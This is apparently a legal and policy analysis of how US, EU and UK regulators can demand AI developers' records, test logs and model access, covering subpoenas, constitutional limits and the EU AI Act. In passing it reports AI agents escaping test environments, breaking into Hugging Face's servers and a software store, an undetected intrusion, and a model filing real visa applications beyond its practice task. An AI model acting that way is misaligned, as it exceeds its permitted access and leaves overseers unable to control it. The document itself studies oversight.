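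An executive whom the FTC calls to testify can use her own right to silence to refuse any question whose answer might expose her to prosecution. But the jury in a later civil case may hold her silence against her.

Sole proprietors have more protection than companies, though not for records that the law makes them keep. In *Shapiro v. United States* (1948), a fruit wholesaler had to surrender sales records that wartime price controls required him to keep. In *Grosso v. United States* (1968), the Court set three conditions for this required-records doctrine: the scheme must be mainly regulatory rather than aimed at criminals, the records must be of a kind the person would customarily keep, and they must have some public character. Frontier developers are companies, so an AI regulator would rarely need the doctrine. It might matter if a statute made a named safety officer keep a personal record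 of her approvals.

European companies have a limited right of silence. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), the Commission was investigating a suspected plastics cartel and had asked a French chemical company what steps it had taken to fix prices. The Court of Justice held that the Commission could demand documents and factual answers, even if they helped prove the case, but could not make the company admit the violation. Applied to AI, this rule would let the Commission ask a developer for the date of every agent escape, but not for confirmation that it had unlawfully failed to report them.

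### Demands that punish speech

The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and association, can block a demand that would otherwise be lawful. In November 2023 Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog, reported that advertisements on the social network X had appeared next to antisemitic posts. In May 2025 the FTC sent Media Matters a 16-page demand covering its budgets, its methods for judging news sources and its communications with similar groups.

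Companies normally can't sue over an FTC demand before the agency tries to enforce it, but Media Matters did. A judge blocked the demand in August, and the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend her order in *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025). The court allowed the early suit because the demand was already doing harm. Groups that used to work with Media Matters had stopped communicating with it, and its staff had held back from reporting on the agency's treatment of an advertising merger.

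To prove retaliation, a plaintiff must show that it engaged in protected speech, that officials responded in a way that would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking again, and that the speech caused the response. The FTC disputed only causation. The judges pointed to hostile remarks by FTC chair Andrew Ferguson's senior staff and to two years of lawsuits and demands against Media Matters. The FTC had also left out the legally required description of the suspected violation. But the judges called the facts apparently unique and warned that Media Matters still faced "daunting legal hurdles".

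The appeals court never ruled on the full appeal. The FTC withdrew the demand on April 16, 2026, and Media Matters dropped its case on May 4 after the agency promised not to send a "substantially similar" one, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Andrew Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair* (2025). The FTC also withdrew a demand to NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, but NewsGuard had already produced more than 41,000 pages.

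In *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport*, decided on April 29, 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously held that a religious non-profit could challenge a state subpoena in federal court before any state court had enforced it. New Jersey's attorney general had demanded the names, addresses and employers of donors to the non-profit, which runs anti-abortion pregnancy centres, while investigating whether its marketing misled people. Justice Gorsuch wrote that such demands discourage association even if they "contemplate disclosure only to government officials" (quoted in Mother Jones, *Supreme Court Just Made It Harder to Investigate Anti-Abortion Crisis Pregnancy Centers*, 2026).

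The Court decided only that First Choice could sue, as King & Spalding's *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women’s Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) emphasises. It did not decide whether the subpoena was lawful. New Jersey asked its state court to rule on that without waiting, according to The Western Journal's *Blue State Continues Attacking Pregnancy Centers After Recent Supreme Court Ruling* (2026). By mid-June First Choice had again asked a federal judge to block the subpoena, Baranauckas (2026) reported in *Anti-Abortion Group Renews Bid To Block NJ's Info Demand*. Press reports mention no ruling since.

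It is less clear how far the decision restrains federal agencies. The Trump administration supported First Choice but said that federal subpoenas follow different rules (Fritze, 2026, *Supreme Court lets faith-based pregnancy centers fight subpoena on First Amendment grounds*). Media Matters argued that the ruling confirmed its own right to sue early (Dreid, 2026, *Media Matters Says Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win*), but its case ended three days later.

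A developer would struggle to use these decisions against a request for agent logs, which reveal little about anyone's political views or associations. It would have a better case against a request for its messages with journalists, campaign groups or employees who criticise the government.

An order to write something new raises a different objection, that it compels speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report, for publication, how they defined categories such as hate speech. A developer might cite the case if a state made it publish an opinion on the risks of its models. The case would help it much less against a confidential demand for existing test results.

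### Could a government use access powers against a disfavoured AI company?

The Trump administration has clashed with Anthropic over how the government may use Claude. Anthropic would not allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in early 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes.

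Two courts disagreed about why the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the company's public statements had been a "substantial motivating factor". The Pentagon's own memorandum had raised Anthropic's risk level because of its dealings with the press, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other statute. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its advocacy (MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) gives the petition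 better odds than most because of the dissent and the conflicting ruling.

Neither case involved a demand for records, but a developer that accused the FTC of retaliation would have to prove the same causal link. Curi reported that in October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on the day the company pitched its share offering to investors. Suspicious timing alone is weak evidence of retaliation, and Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* relays a source's claim that the agency planned to seek testimony from top executives at both companies.

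Courts can block a clearly abusive demand for records. In July 2026 a federal judge barred the Justice Department from obtaining the records of transgender minors treated at a Stanford hospital, calling the demand part of a "bad-faith campaign to intimidate hospitals". The Stanford Daily's *Judge blocks DOJ’s request for medical records of Stanford’s transgender minors* (2026) reports that at least eight earlier federal decisions had quashed similar subpoenas to other hospitals. After those decisions, the department had switched to a grand jury in Texas, a move the judge saw as an attempt to find a friendlier court.

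Media Matters and the hospital's patients could point to officials who had announced their hostility. An official who keeps quiet, cites a genuine incident and drafts a careful demand would be much harder to stop. Even a demand that the agency later withdraws can reveal a company's plans and occupy its executives during a share offering.

A legislature can make hidden abuse of these powers harder by limiting officials' choice of target. If officials must examine every developer above a published threshold on the same schedule, a company can compare its treatment with its rivals'. Officials could still demand more from one company than another, so the statute should require them to record their reasons and an inspector general to review those records. It should also bar the agency from giving a developer's files to officials who are negotiating contracts with that developer.

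### Users' conversations

A developer's files also contain its users' conversations. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars companies that offer messaging or remote computing to the public from disclosing the contents of customers' communications. The Act allows disclosure if the user consents or police get a warrant. Its text also lets agencies use a subpoena for some stored messages if they notify the customer. But in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) a federal appeals court held that the Constitution requires a warrant for emails. Large providers now generally insist on a warrant, and civil agencies such as the FTC can't get criminal warrants.

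Congress wrote the Act long before chatbots existed, and courts have not settled whether it covers them. A developer could argue that it processes users' text on their behalf, as a remote computing service does. An agency could reply that users are writing to the developer's own system, which makes the developer the intended recipient and free to disclose the messages. The Act protects contents held by a remote computing service only if the provider has no right to read them for other purposes, and a company that trains models on its users' chats may have such a right. In 2024 a California appeals court used similar reasoning to hold that the Act did not protect messages on Snapchat and Meta's platforms, though the state's supreme court then took up the case.

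Officials can avoid much of this dispute. The Act does not protect transcripts of agents in a developer's own tests, because no customer is involved. Agencies can subpoena a user's name, payment details and connection times, and can ask complainants for their own chats.

The Act's ban still applies when names are removed, because it has no exception for de-identified messages. Where the Act doesn't apply, removing names weakens the privacy objection, as Magistrate Judge Wang accepted when she ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations. But people often identify themselves in what they write. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches with numbers in place of users' names. Reporters soon used searches about a town in Georgia and people with the surname Arnold to trace one number to Thelma Arnold, a widow who lived there.

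De-identification is enough when the regulator's question is about the model, such as how often it encourages self-harm, and the developer has removed identifying details from the text as well as the account details. The recipients must also be unable to link the text to other data, and must promise not to try. De-identification can't be enough when officials need to know what happened to a particular person. For rare or intimate conversations, it would be safer for the developer to run the regulator's search and return counts, with officials checking a small sample on the developer's premises.

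### What officials may do with the documents

Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority can lose her job and go to prison for up to a year. Companies cannot sue under the Act, but since *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) they have been able to ask a court to stop an agency from unlawfully releasing their documents.

Under the Freedom of Information Act, federal agencies must release records to anyone who requests them unless an exemption applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential if its owner customarily and actually keeps it private, at least when the government has promised secrecy. Companies no longer have to prove that disclosure would cause them substantial competitive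 harm. A developer's unpublished test results should therefore qualify, but text it has already released in a safety report would not.

Exemption 8 of the Freedom of Information Act protects examination reports on financial institutions, and courts read it so broadly that agencies seldom have to release any part of these reports. It would not cover examinations of AI developers unless Congress extended it.

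Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may request only data that is strictly necessary for their task, and must secure it and delete it when they no longer need it. Deletion limits what could be stolen, but a regulator that deletes data too early may lose evidence for a later case. The authorities can also share confidential information with non-EU regulators that have confidentiality agreements with them.

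In the United States, the FTC can give files to other federal and state law enforcement agencies that certify they will keep them confidential and use them only for law enforcement. It can't withhold files from a congressional committee, although it must tell the company about the request. A company's answers in a civil investigation can also reach prosecutors. In *United States v. Kordel* (1970), the Supreme Court let the government use written answers from an FDA civil case to prosecute company officers, though it suggested it might object if officials had brought the civil case only to gather evidence for the criminal one. Wide sharing saves developers from answering the same question several times, but it also leaves copies of their records with more government bodies.

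### When regulators leak

In February 2025 the OCC discovered that an intruder was using an administrator account to read its staff's email. The agency told Congress in April that the breach was a major incident because the messages contained highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition used in examinations. Bloomberg News reported that the intruder had been reading the email of about 100 officials for more than a year and had seen roughly 150,000 messages. JPMorgan Chase and BNY reportedly then cut back the information they sent the OCC electronically.

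None of the confidentiality rules could have stopped the intruder, because the Trade Secrets Act deters employees from leaking and the exemptions control what an agency publishes. A regulator that collects files from every frontier developer would hold several companies' secrets in one place, which would give foreign intelligence services a strong reason to attack it.

In January 2024, hackers also broke into an online tool that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, used to collect chemical plants' security plans and vulnerability assessments. CISA found no evidence that the hackers took any data, and the files were encrypted.

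### Model weights, security details and dangerous test results

The most sensitive AI records need stricter handling than the rest of a developer's documents because leaking them could do irreversible harm. A leaked bank file, by comparison, may embarrass the bank or move its share price.

| Material | Danger if it leaks | Suitable handling |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A thief can run the model and remove its safeguards | Leave them on the developer's servers and let officials test the model there |
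| Security details, such as unrepaired flaws | Attackers can use them before the developer makes repairs | Put them in a separate file that a few named officials can view but not copy |
| Results on weapons or hacking abilities | The prompts and answers may contain working instructions | Give investigators the scores; keep the instructions offline, with cleared specialists |

A regulator can record a cryptographic hash of a model's weights to prove later which version it tested, without keeping a copy of them. The hash is a short code computed from the weights file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The developer keeps the weights under a retention duty, and officials compute the hash again if they return.

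Congress set a useful precedent for the other two kinds of record when it legislated for the nuclear industry. Details of how a nuclear power plant is protected against attack are "safeguards information", which is not classified but is exempt from public records requests. People generally need a work-related reason and a background check to see it, and must lock it away when they are not using it. A similar category for AI would let regulators hire specialists from universities without requiring a full security clearance for each one.

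When inspectors read files on the developer's premises, the company may be able to watch what they search for and guess what they suspect. It might also limit the notes they take, as the proposed FRONTIER Act would allow developers to do with auditors. Inspectors could reduce both problems by bringing their own locked computer and taking their notes with them, while leaving the dangerous passages behind. Most records would not need these arrangements. An alert ticket or a set of board minutes can go to the regulator by ordinary secure transfer once the developer has moved any working exploit or password into the restricted file.

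## Access powers in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Commission can demand a developer's files on a general-purpose AI model in writing and run its own tests on the model, but its officials have no right to enter the developer's offices and read the files there. The Commission exercises these powers through its AI Office and has held them since August 2, 2026, a year after the duties they enforce began to apply. Britain has no equivalent law. Its AI Security Institute tests models with developers' consent, and the British regulators that can compel answers have other jobs, such as overseeing social media.

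### Requests for documents and information

The European Commission may ask a model's provider for the documentation that the AI Act requires it to write, according to the Commission's *Article 91*, which gives the Act's text as amended in July. Article 53 requires every provider to describe how it trained and tested its model. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess the dangers, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

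The Commission may also ask for "any additional information" it needs to assess whether the provider has complied. An investigator would rely most on this phrase, because the required documentation does not include alert tickets, agent transcripts or staff messages.

The Commission can request information without any suspicion or incident. It must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, specify the information it wants, set a deadline and mention the fines for a misleading answer. Its officials may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office, can also ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its work.

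The law firm Orrick expects such requests to be burdensome. In competition cases, where the Commission can also request whatever it considers necessary, a company may have to produce hundreds of thousands of documents, including drafts, which officials value as evidence of the company's true intentions (Orrick's *The EU AI Act*). In one case, the Commission told Facebook's Irish company to produce every document containing certain search terms. Facebook objected that this would include irrelevant and private papers, but the EU's General Court dismissed its challenge in 2023. By then the Commission had agreed to review the most sensitive personal documents in a virtual data room with Facebook's lawyers present.

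The company or its lawyers answer in writing, and the company remains responsible if the lawyers leave something out. An official could ask OpenAI why its on-call staff let the June 27 run continue, but lawyers would probably draft the answer, and she could not insist on hearing from the staff.

### Access to the model

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the national governments. The Office can do this if the information it obtained by request is not enough to assess compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk at EU level, particularly if the scientific panel has issued a formal alert. Officials therefore do not have to exhaust written requests before evaluating the most capable models.

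Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission may request access through the model's interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article doesn't mention weights, but in the implementing regulation it adopted in July, the Commission interpreted the phrase to include them, along with the infrastructure that hosts the model and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test. This access can match or exceed what the provider's own employees have, and the provider must remove any technical limits that would materially impede the evaluation. The Commission would probably win if a developer argued that an implementing regulation cannot add to the Act it implements, because "further appropriate technical means" is loosely worded.

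Officials can also order the provider to switch off logging of what they do with the model. This prevents the provider from guessing what the officials suspect. But without those logs, nobody outside the Commission can check how the officials ran a test, so the Commission would have to keep its own careful record.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. When it judges their independence, it must consider their contracts with any model provider over at least the previous 12 months. Few organisations know how to test frontier models, and most of them work with the developers. METR, for example, would have to explain its dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic.

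The Commission could order OpenAI to restore access to the deactivated research model behind the July attack if the Act covers that model. Lawyers dispute whether it does. As far as is publicly known, the Commission has not used its power to evaluate any model.

### Corrective measures, fines and the right to reply

If the Commission finds a violation or a serious systemic risk, Article 93 lets it require the provider to comply, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

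The European Commission's *Article 101* sets a single maximum fine of 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It applies to breaches of the provider's main duties, unanswered requests, misleading answers and refusals to give access to a model, provided the company acted intentionally or negligently. A company could therefore be fined as much for a false answer about an incident as for the safety failure that caused it. Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, but mistakenly puts the maximum for ignoring a request or refusing access at 1% of turnover.

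The Commission has limited means to pressure a model provider that keeps refusing access. In competition and platform cases, it can impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. Article 101 of the AI Act mentions periodic penalty payments in its rules for setting amounts, but does not give the Commission the power to impose them on model providers.

Article 94, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, also gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product checks. Under that law, authorities must give the exact grounds for a decision and explain how to challenge it. They must normally give the company at least ten working days to comment before they decide.

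Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The provider can see the documents mentioned in the findings, with other companies' secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file under a confidentiality agreement. The Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

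The Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest and an infringement appears likely on first examination. These measures can include keeping a model off the market.

### Powers that the Commission lacks over models

In April 2024 Orrick pointed out that the AI Act gave the Commission no direct power to interview people, take statements or inspect premises in cases about general-purpose models. The Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, gives it such powers. In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act, added inspection powers, but only for some AI systems. A system is a product built around a model, as ChatGPT is built around OpenAI's models.

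The new Article 75a of the EU AI Act applies mainly where one company makes both the AI system and the model inside it. Its text is in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions for areas such as law enforcement, border management and financial institutions.

| | General-purpose models | AI systems under Article 75a | Very large online platforms | Competition cases |
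|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written requests | Yes, with no split between simple requests and decisions | Simple request or decision | Simple request or decision | Simple request or decision |
| Questions to staff | No | Yes, during an inspection | Yes, during an inspection; otherwise only people who agree to an interview | Yes, during an inspection; otherwise only people who agree to an interview |
| Inspection of premises | No | Yes, in the EU | Yes | Yes, including directors' homes with a court's permission |
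| Highest fine for a misleading answer | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, whichever is higher | 1% of turnover | 1% of turnover |

The lack of inspections matters more than the lack of interviews, because formal interviews are voluntary in competition and platform cases too. During an inspection, officials can ask the people present to explain a document, and they can find files that the company would not have thought to send or would have preferred to withhold.

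The AI Office might fill part of this gap by using the rules on systems. If it were investigating ChatGPT, it could enter OpenAI's Dublin office, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. It may use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, but those purposes include supervising OpenAI's models. OpenAI would object that the AI Office was using a power over systems to investigate a model, and no court has yet decided whether that is allowed. EU officials also cannot inspect anything in San Francisco, where most of OpenAI's engineers work, without the company's consent.

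Another, less discussed gap in Article 91 is that it allows the Commission to request information only from the provider. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can also question other businesses that may know about a suspected violation. In a case about a model, it would have to rely on voluntary cooperation to get METR's notes, CrowdStrike's findings or a cloud company's logs, all of which the FTC can compel.

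The Commission also has no express power to order a model provider to preserve records. In January 2026 it used the Digital Services Act to make X keep all its documents on the Grok chatbot until the end of the year. The new rules on AI systems include a similar power, but the articles on models do not. The AI Act itself requires providers to keep few raw logs, so a company could delete agent transcripts before the Commission learned enough to ask for them.

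Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act's intermittent oversight does not equip regulators to monitor autonomous agents or intervene when something goes wrong. The implementing regulation mentions information that companies share in real time through an interface, and has the Commission decide how and for how long they share it. But it does not say when a company must provide such a feed, so a developer could object that a feed goes beyond a request for information.

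### The first requests, in August 2026

The European Commission had planned to use its powers sparingly. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal talks with providers as the Commission's "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. Researchers and campaign groups wanted more. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that co-organised a letter to the Commission, said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The Commission also had to consider the United States. When it announced an €890 million fine on Google under another digital law, President Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies.

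It still sent its first requests within a month. Mondaq divides them into two sets. The first went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, independent external testing and monitoring after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined the informal talks. It asked them to provide the summaries and explain how they complied with copyright law. An AFP report carried by Boursorama (2026) suggests that the figure of 30 may cover both sets.

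Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, gave more detail on October 9 at the scientific panel's special meeting on loss of control. The security questions included whether developers run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). In an interview published the same day, Virkkunen said that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests (Rhein-Zeitung, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026).

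Mondaq dates the first requests to August 29, while Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to August 24. August 24 is more likely to be right. Mätzler's law firm represents model providers in the EU, so he has probably handled one of the letters. August 29 was also a Saturday, and Virkkunen posted about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend, so Mondaq may have mistaken the date of the announcement for the date of the letters.

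The same two sources appear to conflict on whether companies had to answer. Mondaq calls the requests legally binding, but Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". In competition law, a company may lawfully ignore a simple request but must answer one made by formal decision.

The August letters were simple requests in name, but the AI Act required the companies to answer them. Article 91 does not distinguish between simple requests and decisions. A provider "shall supply" what the Commission asks for, and Article 101 allows a fine if it does not. The Act provides for voluntary requests only for AI systems, where the amended text expressly frees companies from any duty to reply. Before the powers took effect, Virkkunen told a questioner that requests for information would become mandatory in August (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European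 Commission’s AI Office*).

A company that had not replied to a letter titled "simple request" could still have argued that it reasonably thought a reply was optional. Article 91 requires the letter to warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, but not of fines for giving no answer. The Commission could avoid this argument by changing the title.

### The November questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

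On November 6, the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, this time about specific incidents. It asked how many had occurred, which had happened in Europe and which models had been involved. Virkkunen disclosed this to four journalists in Lisbon the following week, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. The companies had answered the August requests, and officials were still analysing the replies.

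Virkkunen said both companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, as the Act requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. She added that other companies had also had incidents and that developers sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

Her remark shows how much a duty to report depends on the company. The company decides what counts as an incident, and it can't report one it hasn't noticed. Anthropic did not notice its model's January intrusion for months. A direct question about the total number of incidents is harder to answer selectively. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators of far more losses of control than it had reported publicly. If OpenAI negligently gave the European Commission a misleading number, it would risk a fine of up to 3% of its turnover.

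The Commission has limited capacity to check the answers it receives. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that the Commission have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Mätzler writes that the office has opened channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on others' models. The office could learn from an employee's tip which records to request.

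Virkkunen said information requests always come first and the Commission could open investigations later. Experience with the Digital Services Act suggests such investigations may take a long time. The Commission opened its first formal proceedings under that law, against X, in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later.

### Whether the Act covers models still in testing

Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI had not intended to release, and Anthropic's intrusions happened during pre-release tests. Some lawyers say the AI Act does not cover unreleased models, a dispute that Euronews made public in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

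A good deal of the Act's text supports the lawyers. The Act applies to providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union", in the version reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It exempts models developed and used only for scientific research. Recital 97, quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7* (2024), excludes models used before release for the "sole purpose of research, development and prototyping activities". Recitals only help to interpret a law, but the Act's binding definition of a general-purpose model contains much the same exception.

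A Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model got out of its test environment and affected the EU market. The official gave the attack on Hugging Face as an example (Punto Informatico).

That rule is hard to find in the Act. To place a model on the market, a company has to supply it for distribution or use as part of its business. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, but OpenAI supplied nothing to Hugging Face. The Commission's best textual argument may be that the Act's exemption for testing does not extend to "testing in real world conditions". However, the drafters meant planned trials of AI systems outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had planned to keep its test inside.

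The Commission may be able to get much of the information it wants without its broad reading. Some of the agents in the July attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, and Anthropic later released Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5. Once a model is on the EU market, its provider must document how it tested the model, so a request for records of those tests, including any that went wrong, would be an ordinary request about a marketed model.

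The Commission's powers are harder to apply to the unreleased research model, but Article 91 still allows it to seek information about a provider's compliance in general. Providers of the most capable models must protect those models and the infrastructure they run on. If the internal software store that OpenAI's agents compromised also served models on the European market, the Commission could reasonably ask for the store's logs, whichever model the agents were running on. It would have much less basis for demanding the research model's training records or testing the model itself.

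Internal deployment might give the regulator another basis for access. Recital 97 of the AI Act excludes models used only for research before release, but a model that writes a developer's production code every day goes beyond research. The recital separately exempts purely internal uses, but only if they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer whose unreleased model helps to run its public chatbot could struggle to meet the first condition.

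If the lawyers are right, a developer can keep its most capable model outside the Commission's powers by not selling it in Europe, even while its staff use it for everything else. Under the Commission's reading, the Act starts to apply when a test goes wrong, so the developer would have had no duty to prepare for it. Punto Informatico writes that this broad reading could lead to the Commission's first legal clashes with the companies.

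### Testing by consent in Britain

The AI Security Institute, part of the British government, has tested unreleased models from several leading companies with their agreement. The companies decide what to share and when, and they face no penalty if they stop. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading developers had not yet given the institute the early access they had appeared to promise at a summit the previous November. Cooperation has improved since then but remains voluntary.

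Access by consent has advantages for both sides. A company may be franker with scientists who cannot fine it, and the two can agree on a new kind of test in days. But the institute mainly studies what models can do. It has no right to a developer's incident tickets, staff messages or board papers, so it cannot establish who ignored a warning. In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but Parliament has not passed such a law.

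### What Ofcom can demand

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has some of the strongest information powers in Europe. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, it can require an online service to hand over existing information or generate new information. It can require the service to let Ofcom officials watch remotely, in real time, how an algorithm works or performs in a test. It can also interview staff, enter premises, commission a skilled person's report and seek information from outsiders who may hold it.

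A company that breaks these rules can face a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom can require the company to name a senior manager responsible for its answer. That manager may commit a crime by failing to take reasonable steps to prevent certain offences, such as giving false information.

Ofcom can use these powers only for its online safety work. The Act covers services where users share content with one another, search services and pornography sites. A chatbot that searches the web may count as a search service, but one that only talks to a single user may fall outside the Act. In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into X over sexual images people had made with Grok. It later said it could not investigate how the separate Grok service created such images because of the way the Act applies to chatbots.

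The government promised in February 2026 to bring all chatbots under the Act's rules on illegal content. This change would still concern what chatbots show their users. An agent that escapes from a laboratory test has no users, so Ofcom would find it hard to connect the developer's logs of the escape to online safety.

Ofcom has also had trouble getting information from companies with no presence in Britain. 4chan, an American message board, sued Ofcom in an American court in August 2025. That October Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 for ignoring its requests for information, and 4chan refused to pay. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have offices and many customers in Britain, so they could not ignore a British regulator as easily.

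### Ordering a company to run a test

Britain's data protection regulator can examine how a company handles personal data without suspecting a violation, and its officials can enter premises and watch the processing. These powers could cover a developer's training data or stored chats, but not a test that involves no personal data.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has the most unusual power of the three British regulators. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, it can order a company to perform a specified demonstration or test, or to change its usual conduct temporarily, to produce information. It could, for example, order Google to vary, for some users, how its AI-written search summaries choose sources, then report how many people clicked through to a publisher's site. The CMA can fine a company that refuses up to 1% of its worldwide turnover, plus up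 to 5% of daily turnover for each day the refusal continues.

Like Ofcom, the CMA can demand information only for its own work, which here is regulating companies with lasting power in digital markets. Its first designations, in October 2025, covered Google's search business and the mobile platforms of Apple and Google. The search designation includes Google's AI summaries but not its Gemini assistant. A test of whether an unreleased model can break into computers would have little to do with competition.

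However, the same method would suit an AI safety regulator. Officials could tell a developer to rerun the July test with solvable tasks and count how many agents still looked for a way out. The weights would stay on the developer's servers, and the regulator would not need the computing power to run the model. But the developer's engineers would control the experiment and could choose settings that made the model look safer. The regulator would need to specify the prompts, tools and number of runs, have its own staff watch, and keep the power to run its own tests on the model if the results looked wrong.

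## American AI laws and bills that give access to records

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to send officials some of their safety documents. Neither law appears to give those officials a new power to demand the agent transcripts, alert tickets or staff messages behind those documents. In 2023, the federal government claimed a similar power under the Defense Production Act of 1950.

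### The federal reporting duty of 2023

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to collect information on "dual-use foundation models", meaning very capable models that could threaten national security. According to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, developers had to report how they trained the models and secured the training, who held the weights and how the weights were protected, and how the models performed in red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Companies also had to report large computing clusters, according to Mobile World Live's *US sets AI safety test rules*. Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to clusters that could perform 10^20 operations per second. Models trained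 mainly on biological sequences had a much lower threshold.

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, mainly section 705, which lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the Act. The section also covers sworn testimony and inspections of a company's books and premises, and it is closer to a bank examiner's power than any other federal power over AI developers. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $10,000.

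Officials had mostly used section 705 for one-time surveys of particular industries. The Institute's memorandum calls an indefinite reporting duty unusual and potentially troubling as a matter of executive overreach, but it finds the public arguments against the order's legality weak. Critics said, for example, that the Act is about production, not restriction, but that objection is stronger against a licence requirement than against a questionnaire.

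The Commerce Department began requiring reports by the end of January 2024. That September it proposed a rule requiring developers to notify it every quarter of any covered training they planned for the next six months, and to answer its questions within 30 days. The rule never became final. President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, before any court had ruled on the reporting duty.

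A president could try to revive the duty with a new order, as long as Congress keeps renewing section 705. The 2019 renewal ran only to September 2025. ARI's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) asked the administration to do this for cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive risks. The administration chose a voluntary scheme instead. Under an order Trump signed in June, developers can let the government review an advanced model for up to 30 days before release. An earlier version allowed 90 days, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

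### The October 2026 instruction to report incidents

In late September 2026, Anthropic discovered that a model it was testing had submitted visa applications to the State Department. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model was supposed to complete a practice form, but found the real one online when the practice form failed to load. The model submitted 20 incomplete applications between May and August, and the department processed none of them. Anthropic told the department on October 8.

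The next day, the leaders of the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and that the process was "not optional". The full statement, published in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), cites no statute and names no penalty. It also doesn't define an incident, give a deadline in hours or name an office to receive reports.

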